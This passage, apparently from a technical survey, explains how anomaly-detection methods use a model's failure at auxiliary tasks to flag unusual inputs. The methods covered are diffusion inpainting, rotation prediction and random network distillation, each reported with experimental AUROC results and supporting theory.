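1. Divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid and hide every other square, as on a checkerboard.
2. Let the diffusion model fill in the hidden squares.
3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the result and the original.
4. Do this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and use the median distance as the anomaly score.

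Filling in the hidden squares, or inpainting, requires no extra training. The hidden squares start as pure noise. After each denoising step, the program replaces the visible squares with the originals, noised to the current level, so the model has to produce content that fits its surroundings. Swapping the hidden and visible squares ensures that the program hides every part of the image at least once, and taking the median reduces the effect of an unusually good or bad repair.

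On 12 pairings of image collections, the method's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.651 for a plain autoencoder. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the method reached 0.992 on house numbers but only 0.607 on the near anomalies of CIFAR-100, where a detector using features from a network trained on other images reached 0.806. With house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, the autoencoder scored 0.981 and the method 0.914.

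Adding noise to an image sets much the same task as masking it. When Liu and colleagues added noise up to step 500 of 1,000 instead of masking, the AUROC was slightly lower on all three pairings they tested, for instance 0.976 instead of 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

### How much damage to do

If an image is damaged too little, the model can repair an anomaly from what remains of it, but if the damage is too great, the model has to generate most of the image, and even a normal one comes back different. In Graham and colleagues' tests, a model trained on images of house numbers still rebuilt them recognizably after noise up to step 500 or 600. Reconstructions of anomalies began to look different from the originals after step 100 and were almost unrecognizable by step 400. Beyond about step 700, the output was essentially a new image, whatever the input.

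A single noise level rarely suits every case. Graham and colleagues tested a detector that adds noise up to one fixed step and measures squared error. Raising that step from 250 to 500 increased the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.378 to 0.510, but with the two collections swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.748. Averaging over many levels avoids having to choose one but takes more computation. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another approach, which sets the noise level for each image separately and adds more noise when the image looks less normal.

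The size of the hidden area matters in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and used handwritten Japanese characters as anomalies. Hiding one large square in the centre gave an AUROC below chance, because too little of the digit remained to determine the rest. A checkerboard of 4 by 4 squares gave 0.923, 8 by 8 gave 0.984 and 16 by 16 gave 0.997. But for large photographs of faces, hiding the centre worked slightly better than the 8-by-8 checkerboard. Faces are so regular that the model could plausibly fill a large gap, and it put face-like features into pictures of other things.

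### How to measure the difference

The choice of distance was about as important as the damage. Graham and colleagues tested their method with each distance separately:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Autoencoder, squared error | Denoising, squared error | Denoising, LPIPS | Denoising, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
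| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |

In the first row, denoising alone did not bring the AUROC up to chance, and most of the improvement came with LPIPS. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their inpainting method scored only 0.155 on this pairing with squared error. Both teams scored the plain autoencoder by squared error, so comparing either method with it overstates the benefit of the repair task.

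LPIPS also uses outside knowledge, because its network was trained on a separate collection of photographs. As the lower rows of the table show, it is not always the best choice. With CIFAR-10 images as normal and CIFAR-100 images as anomalies, Liu and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.713 by comparing features from a different pretrained network. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) found that LPIPS missed differences between original and repaired images, and compared deeper features instead.

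### Later tests and a move away from repair

Repair makes anomalies harder to rebuild, but simple images still have an advantage. In the two-pixel example, the faint anomaly (0.2, −0.2) scores 0.08 at every noise level. At the middle level, the normal image (2, 2) scores higher, at 2, so the detector misses the anomaly.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, describe this mathematically. Let $R_{\text{normal}}$ be the average error of the best possible denoiser for normal images when it works on normal images, and $R_{\text{OOD}}$ the corresponding error for a denoiser designed for the anomalies. If the detector uses the denoiser for normal images, the average error on anomalies exceeds the average error on normal images by

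$$\Delta = \left(R_{\text{OOD}} - R_{\text{normal}}\right) + M,$$

where $M$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the anomalies. $M$ is never negative, but $\Delta$ is negative if the anomalies are easy enough to denoise. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as normal data, the researchers estimated that $M$ made up for only 18 to 51 percent of this advantage. The average squared error was therefore lower on the anomalies.

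A second cause is that heavy noise can make a model blend different kinds of normal image. Suppose a pixel is always −1 or 1 in normal images and 0 in an anomaly. Under heavy noise, both normal values are about equally likely, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is close to 0, which is right for the anomaly but wrong for every normal image.

Javid and colleagues retested both repair methods on 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, faces and house numbers. Graham and colleagues' method averaged an AUROC of 0.817 and took 3.62 seconds per image, using 350 runs of the network instead of the original 5,050. Lift, Map, Detect averaged 0.771 and took 190.85 seconds per image. It scored 0.821 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, well below the 0.992 that Liu and colleagues had reported, so the method's results seem to depend on how it is implemented.

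Their own detector, DUO, averaged 0.897 and took 0.28 seconds. It combines the repair error with a second score, which measures how strongly activations inside the diffusion model respond to tiny changes in the noisy image. The second score isn't checked against a correct answer, so only the repair error measures failure at an auxiliary task. Anomalies that resemble the normal data remained difficult. DUO reached 0.657 with CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies.

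Other recent detectors do not repair the image. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) add a little noise to an image, run the diffusion model once, and measure how far its internal activations are from their usual values on normal images. Their method's average AUROC was 0.887 with one type of diffusion model and 0.916 with another. Graham and colleagues' method, which runs the model 364 times per image, scored about 0.55 with both.

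However, that comparison puts repair at a disadvantage. All methods used the same model, trained on CIFAR-10, even when the normal data were faces or house numbers. There is no reason to expect that model to repair faces or house numbers better than anomalies, so the comparison does not measure how well repair works with a model trained on the normal data.

*InvAD* (2025) runs a diffusion model backwards, from the input towards noise, and flags the input if the resulting noise is atypical. This is meant to make detection faster and more accurate. In medical imaging, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also reports a recent shift towards methods that do not reconstruct the input.

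Researchers still use denoising error where one run of the network is enough. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset of recorded actions and their results. The detector adds noise to an action or to a description of the situation, removes the noise in a single pass, and flags large errors. It varies the noise level at random so that detection doesn't depend on a single level. In the same field, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the probability that an input is abnormal.

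## A classifier that guesses how an image was rotated

Detectors that rebuild or repair an image depend heavily on how they measure the difference between two images. An auxiliary task with a short answer avoids that choice. A program can turn a photograph by 90 degrees and ask a classifier which way up it now is, and the classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, built a detector on tasks of this kind. It works as follows when the normal images all show one kind of object, such as horses:

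1. Apply each of 72 fixed transformations to every normal image, and label each copy with the number of its transformation.
2. Train a classifier to name the transformation from the copy alone.
3. For a new image, make the same 72 copies and let the classifier name the transformation of each.
4. Flag the image if the classifier's answers are worse or less typical than its answers for normal images.

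The transformations are all the combinations of four choices: mirroring the image or not, shifting it up, down or not at all, shifting it left, right or not at all, and rotating it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 transformations. Each shift moves the image by a quarter of its height or width. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so one class yields 360,000 labelled copies.

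To tell a horse from an upside-down horse, the classifier has to learn something about where the legs and head belong, and this knowledge may be useless for other objects. Golan and El-Yaniv looked for such knowledge in a classifier trained on the handwritten digit 3. They took images of a 0 and gradually changed the pixels to raise the detector's normality score. The zeros came to resemble threes, while images that already showed a 3 hardly changed.

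### From answers to an anomaly score

The simplest score in keeping with the general recipe is the average log loss. With four rotations $r$, let $R_r(x)$ be the image $x$ turned by $r$ degrees, and $p(r \mid R_r(x))$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Then

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big).$$

Suppose that, for the four rotations of a familiar image, the classifier assigns the correct answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. The losses are about 0.03, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, which average about 0.04. For an unfamiliar image, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25, and the average loss is about 1.05. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all four rotations has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39.

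In early experiments, Golan and El-Yaniv averaged the correct-answer probabilities without taking logarithms. This gives 0.965 for the first image and about 0.36 for the second, so both scores rank the first image as more normal. The rankings can differ when the classifier makes one confident mistake. An image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.001 looks much more normal than the second image by average probability (0.72 against 0.36), but less normal by average log loss (1.76 against 1.05).

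Both scores use only the probability of the correct answer. Golan and El-Yaniv's final score also considers how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, such as softmax outputs. For each transformation $i$, they fit the distribution's parameters $\alpha_{ij}$ to the classifier's outputs on the training images. If $y_{ij}(x)$ is the probability of answer $j$ for copy $i$ of a new image, the score is

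$$n(x) = \sum_i \sum_j (\alpha_{ij} - 1)\, \log y_{ij}(x).$$

A higher value means a more normal image, so the anomaly score is $-n(x)$. Setting $\alpha_{ij}$ to 2 for the correct answer and 1 for all others would give the same ranking as the average log loss. Fitting the parameters instead gives weights that reflect the classifier's usual answers and mistakes.

The difference matters for objects that look the same upside down. For the unrotated copy of a normal image, the classifier would typically give "0 degrees" and "180 degrees" a probability of 0.5 each, which is a log loss of 0.69. An anomaly for which it gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a log loss of 0.01 and passes as normal. If the fitted parameters for the two answers are both 20, this copy contributes 19 × (log 0.5 + log 0.5) = −26 to $n(x)$ for the normal image, but 19 × (log 0.99 + log 0.01) = −88 for the anomaly. The Dirichlet score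 therefore catches the anomaly because the classifier's answer is untypical, even though the classifier did unusually well on it.

Golan and El-Yaniv described the simpler score as only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger gap. Without the Dirichlet step, the average AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.935 to 0.798 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Results on some types of clothing also varied widely between training runs.

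### Tests with one normal class

In the main experiments, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a detector on one class at a time and used all the other classes in the same collection as anomalies. They compared it with six other detectors. Two were one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the normal data, and most of the rest relied on autoencoders or image generators. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all choices of normal class:

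| Images | Best other detector | Naming transformations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.648 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of classes | 0.631 | 0.787 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Cats and dogs, 2 classes | 0.525 | 0.888 |

Golan and El-Yaniv gave the support vector machines an unfair advantage by choosing their settings in hindsight to maximize the AUROC. Even so, the best of the other detectors did little better than chance at telling cats from dogs.

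The AUROC varied widely between classes. It was about 0.96 with cars or horses as the normal class, but 0.724 with cats and 0.747 with airplanes, no better than a support vector machine that used an autoencoder's features. The detector did worst on mixed groups in CIFAR-100, such as household electrical devices (0.591) and invertebrates other than insects (0.580). Golan and El-Yaniv attribute this to the variety within these groups.

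*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) improved the method by having the classifier make three separate predictions about each copy: how far it was rotated, whether it was shifted vertically, and whether it was shifted horizontally. The detector adds up the probabilities of the correct answers, and a low total indicates an anomaly. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.901, compared with 0.873 for a classifier trained to separate the normal class from a large, varied collection of other images.

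On larger photographs from 30 classes of the ImageNet collection, that classifier scored 0.561 and a detector using only rotations scored 0.653. Adding shifts raised the rotation detector's score to 0.779. Adding self-attention instead, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, raised it to 0.816, so the network's design mattered about as much as the choice of questions. Using both, plus a question about whether the program had resized the image, raised the score to 0.857.

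In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that tests of this kind are unrealistic because a real system with one normal class usually has to find subtle variations of the same object, such as a slightly damaged part, rather than tell horses from trucks. They recommend training a classifier on all but one class and testing whether it recognizes the missing class as unfamiliar.

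### Adding the task to an ordinary classifier

A rotation task can also run alongside a main task, as image reconstruction did in ALVINN. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it a second set of outputs for naming the rotation. Their anomaly score combined the average rotation loss with a measure of how far the class probabilities were from being all equal. They compared this with an ordinary classifier that flagged images with a low maximum softmax probability:

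| Anomalies | Maximum softmax probability | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.919 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 0.879 | 0.974 |
| Photographs of places | 0.877 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.909 |
| Average over eight collections | 0.914 | 0.962 |

The improvement on near anomalies looks smaller at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of anomalies, the average false positive rate fell from 28.7 to 16.0 percent, but for CIFAR-100 images it fell only from 45.9 to 44.9 percent. At that setting, the detector would still falsely flag almost half of the normal images.

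Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from checking the rotation answers at run time. Ahmed and Courville also trained classifiers to name rotations, but then used only the maximum softmax probability to detect anomalies. They measured average precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different thresholds. When they left out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, the rotation training raised average precision from 34.9 to 40.2 percent. It helped much less with finer distinctions, raising average precision from 23.9 to 24.7 percent for a hunting dog of an unknown breed and from 21.5 to 21.7 percent for an unknown type of car.

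Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, offer an explanation. They prove that if a network's last hidden layer is linear, training it to recognize $C$ classes confines its features to a space of at most $C$ dimensions. Adding a second set of outputs for $T$ transformations raises the limit to $C + T$. For CIFAR-10 with four rotations, the limit rises from 10 to 14. The features of normal images then don't have to spread out as much, which leaves more room for anomalies to look different. Their detector also ignores the rotation predictions at run time.

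### What a wrong rotation says about the main task

Rotation errors are useful to an operator if they rise when the main task is going badly. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, tested this on networks trained for both tasks. They made 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, for example by adding noise, blur or fog, or by changing the colours, and measured accuracy on both tasks for each version. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.977. On a set of larger photographs with 12 classes, it was 0.883.

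This let them estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. A network trained on handwritten digits was right on 23 percent of photographed house numbers, and the estimate from its rotation accuracy was 25 percent. On a different collection of handwritten digits, it was right on 66 percent, and the estimate was 53 percent. Learning to name rotations did not reduce the network's accuracy at its main task, but learning to solve jigsaws reduced it by about two percentage points.

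Deng and colleagues suggest that the accuracies fall together because both tasks use the same features, which fog or noise can make unreliable. On this explanation, a high rotation loss is a sign that the network's features do not suit the image, but it does not directly measure whether the object belongs to a known class. All the altered images still showed objects from the training classes, and Deng and colleagues advise using a separate detector to reject objects from new classes. The correlation is also between averages over whole collections of images, so it does not show how well a single image's rotation loss predicts an error on that image.

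### False alarms and missed anomalies

A ball looks much the same at any rotation. If most normal images have a clear top and bottom but a few show balls, the classifier can only guess the rotation of those few. Their loss will be close to 1.39, and the detector will flag them although they are normal. If all normal images show balls, they will all have a high loss, and the detector would need a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Deng and colleagues note that even a person may be unable to tell how far an image of a ball or an airplane has been rotated. This may be one reason airplanes were a difficult normal class for Golan and El-Yaniv.

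A familiar object at an unfamiliar angle can also cause a false alarm. If someone photographs a car with the camera held sideways, the unrotated copy looks to the classifier like a car turned by 90 degrees. Its answers for all four copies are then wrong by a quarter turn, and possibly very confident, so the loss can be higher than for an unknown object. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the main task, because a main classifier that has seen only upright cars may also fail on a sideways one.

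The method can miss anomalies that share the cues that reveal the rotation of normal images. A classifier trained on cars might learn that the sky is at the top and the road at the bottom. It could then identify the rotation of a photograph of a horse on a road just as easily. A network that predicts shifts could use a similar shortcut. Golan and El-Yaniv fill the gap left by a shift with a reflection of the image, so the network might detect the shift from the reflection without recognizing the object.

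Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated how much depends on the pairing of task and data, using classifiers that had to distinguish only two transformations:

| Normal digit | Anomaly | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Mirrored or not | 0.646 |
| 3 | 8 | Mirrored or not | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | Shifted by 7 pixels or not | 0.919 |

An 8 looks almost the same in a mirror, so a classifier trained on eights learns little from trying to recognize mirrored images. A mirrored 3 is easy to recognize, so the same task works well when the classifier is trained on threes and eights are the anomalies. Recognizing shifts works well for eights, although Jézéquel and colleagues found vertical shifts too easy to recognize for the task to be useful on other images.

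### Data without a top or bottom

Bergman and Hoshen extended the method to data such as medical measurements and records of network traffic, which have no orientation. They treat each record as a list of numbers $x$ and transform it with a matrix $W_m$ and a list of numbers $b_m$:

$$T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m.$$

Rotating an image by quarter turns, shifting it and mirroring it are special cases. For other data, Bergman and Hoshen filled the matrices with random numbers, set $b_m$ to zero and trained a network to tell which matrix had produced a given output. They used up to 256 matrices, and results on network traffic were poor with fewer than 16.

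They also changed how the classifier computes its answers. An ordinary classifier learns to distinguish transformed normal records from each other, and its answers for anything else are arbitrary. Their detector, GOAD, instead gives each transformation a centre, which is the average position of its normal training examples in the network's feature space. The probability of a transformation falls with the squared distance to its centre. This alone isn't enough, because probabilities depend only on the differences between distances. If an anomaly's squared distances from two centres are 100 and 110, the nearer one gets a probability of

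$$\frac{e^{-100}}{e^{-100}+e^{-110}} \approx 0.99995,$$

although the anomaly is far from both. GOAD therefore adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each exponential term. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the constant outweighs both terms and each centre gets a probability of about 0.5. For a normal record close to one centre, the constant makes almost no difference.

Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on records of simulated network traffic in which the anomalies were attacks. They set the threshold so that the number of alarms equalled the number of attacks. About 98.9 percent of GOAD's alarms were real, compared with 95.9 percent for the best alternative, a group of autoencoders. On two small medical datasets, GOAD did about as well as the autoencoders. On CIFAR-10, it reached an average AUROC of 0.882 using Golan and El-Yaniv's transformations instead of random matrices. Random matrices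 worked poorly on images because they scramble the order of the pixels, which image networks rely on.

Another advantage of random transformations is that an attacker may not know them. Bergman and Hoshen altered anomalous images so that one network would classify their transformations correctly more often. That network's accuracy on the images rose by 12.8 percent, but the accuracy of a network trained on other transformations rose by only 3 percent.

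Later comparisons were less favourable. *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (Mai, Davies and Griffin, 2023) describes an experiment in which Reiss and colleagues found that GOAD did worse than a much simpler method, which measures how far a new record is from the most similar training records. Mai and colleagues tried a wider range of auxiliary tasks on 26 datasets, including identifying which rotation or column reordering had been applied and restoring altered values. They applied the same simple method to the features the networks had learned, rather than using the networks' errors. No task's features gave better results overall than the original data.

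In one dataset of network connections, attacks were easy to find in the original three columns, but with features from the rotation task, the AUROC of the simple method fell to 0.718. Other detectors still scored about 0.99 on the same features, so the features still contained the information needed to find attacks. Mai and colleagues concluded that the networks had added irrelevant features, which made distances less useful for separating attacks from normal records. Pixels contain a lot of irrelevant detail that a network can learn to discard, whereas the columns of a table are often informative already.

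### Choosing a task without anomalies

An engineer can discover from normal data alone that a task is too hard, but needs anomalies to find out whether it is too easy. Eights alone, for instance, would have been enough to show that mirroring was a bad choice for them.

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, charge that researchers have in effect used the anomalies in their tests to pick transformations. Golan and El-Yaniv, for example, also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve of images, and dropped these transformations because performance got worse. If they judged performance by how well the system detected anomalies, they relied on examples that a real user would not have. The same concern applies to the steps Hendrycks and colleagues took to raise their ImageNet result from 0.653 to 0.857. Choices that suit the test anomalies give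 better results than a user should expect on other kinds of anomalies.

Mai and colleagues avoided this by selecting the networks with the lowest loss on normal data, and their results were disappointing. When they replaced the real anomalies with artificial ones, the best task depended on the type of anomaly. The rotation task and the task of identifying which columns a program had altered beat the original data when anomalies broke the usual relationships between columns. No auxiliary task helped when anomalies were scattered widely across the range of the data.

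Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Many tasks make light work*, propose using artificial anomalies to make such choices. They made five kinds of change to healthy medical scans: inserting a patch from another scan in the same collection, inserting a patch from a different collection, pulling part of the image inwards, pushing part of it outwards, and gradually changing the brightness. They trained networks on some kinds and used the others to make decisions such as when to stop training. Performance on the held-out kinds is used to estimate performance on real diseases that the network has never seen.

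Their networks learn to mark the changes directly, so they do not detect anomalies through failure. But engineers could use the same procedure to compare auxiliary tasks, by measuring how well each one separates healthy scans from scans with artificial changes. In Baugh and colleagues' tests, the networks worked well on real diseases. They marked brain tumours pixel by pixel with an average precision of 76.2 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison, even though real anomalies were used to choose the earlier methods' scores.

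The artificial anomalies still have to resemble the real ones in the respects that matter, and nobody can confirm this without real examples. The procedure also requires choosing how many kinds of change to train on and how many to hold out. For brain tumours, training each network on one kind and holding out four gave the 76.2 percent, while training on four and holding out one gave 52.5 percent. For abnormal chest X-rays, training on four was slightly better, at 80.5 percent instead of 78.4.

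## A network that copies a random function

A classifier can sometimes identify the rotation of an unfamiliar image from a cue it learned in training, such as sky at the top. Random network distillation (RND) avoids such cues by training one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random. These outputs are arbitrary, so the copying network can learn them only from examples, all of which come from the training data.

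The procedure has three steps:

1. Create a target network $g$ with random weights and freeze it. It turns each input into a list of $K$ numbers.
2. Create a predictor network $u$ with different random weights, and train it on normal data to match the target's output.
3. For a new input $x$, run both networks and use the mean squared difference as the anomaly score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2.$$

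Suppose $K$ is 3. For a familiar input, the target returns (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) and the predictor returns (0.5, −1.1, 0.7), so the score is about 0.007. For an unfamiliar input, the target returns (−0.9, 0.3, 1.1) and the predictor returns (−0.1, 0.5, 0.2), so the score is about 0.5. The detector averages over several outputs because the predictor can get one nearly right by luck, as it does with the second output here.

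RND works on any numeric input and requires neither a measure of the difference between two images nor a choice of transformations. It is also fast, because each check runs each network only once, whereas Graham and colleagues' repair method needed thousands of runs.

However, a predictor can still match a random function on unfamiliar inputs. The two networks often have the same design, so a predictor with the target's weights would have zero error on every input. Training does not normally find those weights, but the training loss does not rule them out. This method therefore also assumes that the predictor will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

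### From exploration to warnings

Burda and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In some video games, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever finds one. RND gives the agent a bonus proportional to the copying error, which rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations. The predictor keeps training on the situations the agent visits, so the bonus for each one shrinks with repeated visits and the agent moves on to others.

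When an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, other researchers subtract the copying error from the estimated value of an action instead of adding it, which discourages actions unlike the recorded ones. Ciosek and colleagues (2020) used the copying error to estimate the uncertainty of a trained model's predictions, which is closer to anomaly detection. For anomaly detection, engineers stop training the predictor before they put the system into use, because otherwise an anomaly that occurred often enough would stop raising an alarm.

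### Certificates that should return zero

The correct answer can even be the same for every input. In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) take the features $\phi(x)$ of a trained classifier, which are the numbers in its last hidden layer. They train a set of simple functions of these features, called certificates, to return zero for every training input. In the linear version, each certificate is a column of a matrix $C$, and the anomaly score is $\lVert C^T\phi(x)\rVert^2$, the sum of the certificates' squared outputs.

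This task has a useless solution. If all the weights in $C$ are zero, the certificates return zero for the training data and for everything else, so the detector misses every anomaly. RND doesn't have this problem because its target varies from input to input. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz prevent it by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_C \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(C^T\phi(x_i),\,0\big) + \lambda\,\lVert C^TC - I\rVert.$$

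The penalty is zero only if every certificate has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The length condition rules out zero weights. Perpendicularity stops the certificates from all learning the same function, in which case they would detect only anomalies that differ from the training data in one direction.

In the two-pixel example, the training images lie on the diagonal, so the certificate $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ returns zero for all of them. It returns $6/\sqrt{2}$ for (3, −3) and zero for (30, 30). Squaring these outputs gives scores of 18 and 0, the same as the linear autoencoder's. With squared error as the loss, certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least, which are the same directions a linear autoencoder discards.

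To test the method, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz split four image collections at random into five normal and five anomalous classes, and trained classifiers on the normal ones. All the detectors in the table used features from these classifiers:

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Certificates without the penalty | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
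| RND | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90. Certificates trained without it did not collapse to zero, perhaps because training stopped before they did. The penalty works only because it does not force the certificates to be exactly perpendicular and of length 1. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz used as many certificates as features, so if it did, the score would equal the squared length of the feature vector, regardless of its direction.

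RND did little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The certificates used the same features and detected most anomalies, so the features were not the cause. The anomalies were near ones, from the same collections as the normal images, and RND's predictor apparently copied the target almost as well on them as on new normal images.

### Copying error and ensembles

For several years, researchers used RND without a theory of what its error measures. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relates RND to the deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions agree near the training data and tend to diverge elsewhere, so their variance is a common measure of uncertainty.

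The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It is large if the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ depend on the weights in a similar way, so that a step raising one also raises the other. In a network of finite width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays fixed throughout training.

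A formula then gives the trained network's output. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their correct answers and $f_0$ the network before training. After training, the output for a new input $x$ is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + A_x\big(Y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad A_x = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The bracket contains the corrections that the network had to learn on the training inputs, and $A_x$ determines how much they change the output at $x$. If $x$ is a training input, the correction is complete, so the output is right. If $x$ is unrelated to all the training inputs, $A_x$ is zero and the output stays at its random initial value.

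The members of an ensemble share $A_x$ and $Y$, so they differ only in the random part, $f_0(x) - A_x f_0(X)$. In RND, the correct answers are the target's outputs $g(X)$. Substituting these into the formula gives the copying error:

$$u(x) - g(x) = \delta(x) - A_x\,\delta(X), \qquad \delta = u_0 - g.$$

This is the random part of an ensemble member's output, with $\delta$ in place of $f_0$. Because $u_0$ and $g$ are independent random networks of the same design, $\delta$ has twice the variance of $f_0$. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the variance of the ensemble:

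$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-g(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big].$$

The factor of one half does not change which inputs score highest. The expectation is an average over all random starts, whereas a real detector has one target and one predictor. Zanger and colleagues show that giving the networks several outputs can compensate for this. In the infinite-width limit, a network's outputs are statistically independent even though they share hidden layers. Half the score of a detector with $K$ outputs then has the same distribution as the variance measured in an ensemble of $K+1$ networks, so one predictor with 64 outputs can replace 65 separately trained networks. The score still varies randomly, with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 71 percent for 4 outputs and 18 percent for 64.

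The answers $Y$ do not appear in the variance, so in this limit the score depends on where the training inputs lie and on the design of the networks, but not on the main task. For example, it cannot indicate that a familiar type of input is hard to classify.

The proof assumes infinitely wide layers and training on the whole of a fixed dataset at once, in infinitely small steps, until the training error reaches zero. It also assumes that the ensemble members, predictor and target have the same architecture and independent random starting weights. Real networks have finite layers and train on small batches. They also learn new features during training, which a fixed kernel rules out. Zanger and colleagues leave open how much of the equivalence holds in such networks. They trained small networks on 10 artificial points and tested them on 5,000 points, and the gap between RND errors and ensemble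 variances shrank steadily as the layers got wider.

### A target that gives Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it to a posterior using data. The spread of the posterior's functions at $x$ measures the uncertainty there. A deep ensemble does not exactly match this posterior, because one kernel, $\kappa$, describes how its random initial functions vary and another, $\Theta$, describes how it learns.

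Zanger and colleagues make the two kernels match by changing RND's target. The tangent kernel is a sum of two parts, one from the weights in the last layer and one from the weights in all earlier layers. The last-layer part equals $\kappa$, so the predictor's random starting output already supplies it. The new target supplies the rest. It measures how the untrained predictor's output responds to small changes in its earlier weights, and combines these responses using random coefficients. The starting error $\delta$ then varies according to $\Theta$, and the expected squared error after training is

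$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much of it the data remove. Their difference is exactly the variance, without halving, of the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network whose prior has the kernel $\Theta$. Each output's error is also a random sample of how far a plausible function might be from the average prediction. Adding this error to the average gives a sample from the posterior, so a detector with $K$ outputs yields up to $K$ samples from one training run.

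Even if the score matches the uncertainty from Bayesian inference, it may not be high on unfamiliar inputs. If the prior favours functions that change slowly, a few data points leave little uncertainty even at some distance from them.

### When the predictor copies too well

Autoencoders can rebuild images they were never trained on, and RND's predictor can also copy the target where it had no training data. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with training points arranged in a ring. RND gave high scores to some points outside the ring but low scores to the empty space in the middle.

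They explain it with two kernels. The target's kernel $k$ describes how similar the random target's outputs are at two inputs. The predictor's tangent kernel $\Theta$ determines the weights $A_x$, as before. With very many outputs, the score approaches

$$s(x) = k(x,x) - 2A_x\,k(X,x) + A_x\,k(X,X)\,A_x^T.$$

This formula treats the predictor's output before training as zero, so it leaves out half of the randomness in Zanger and colleagues' version.

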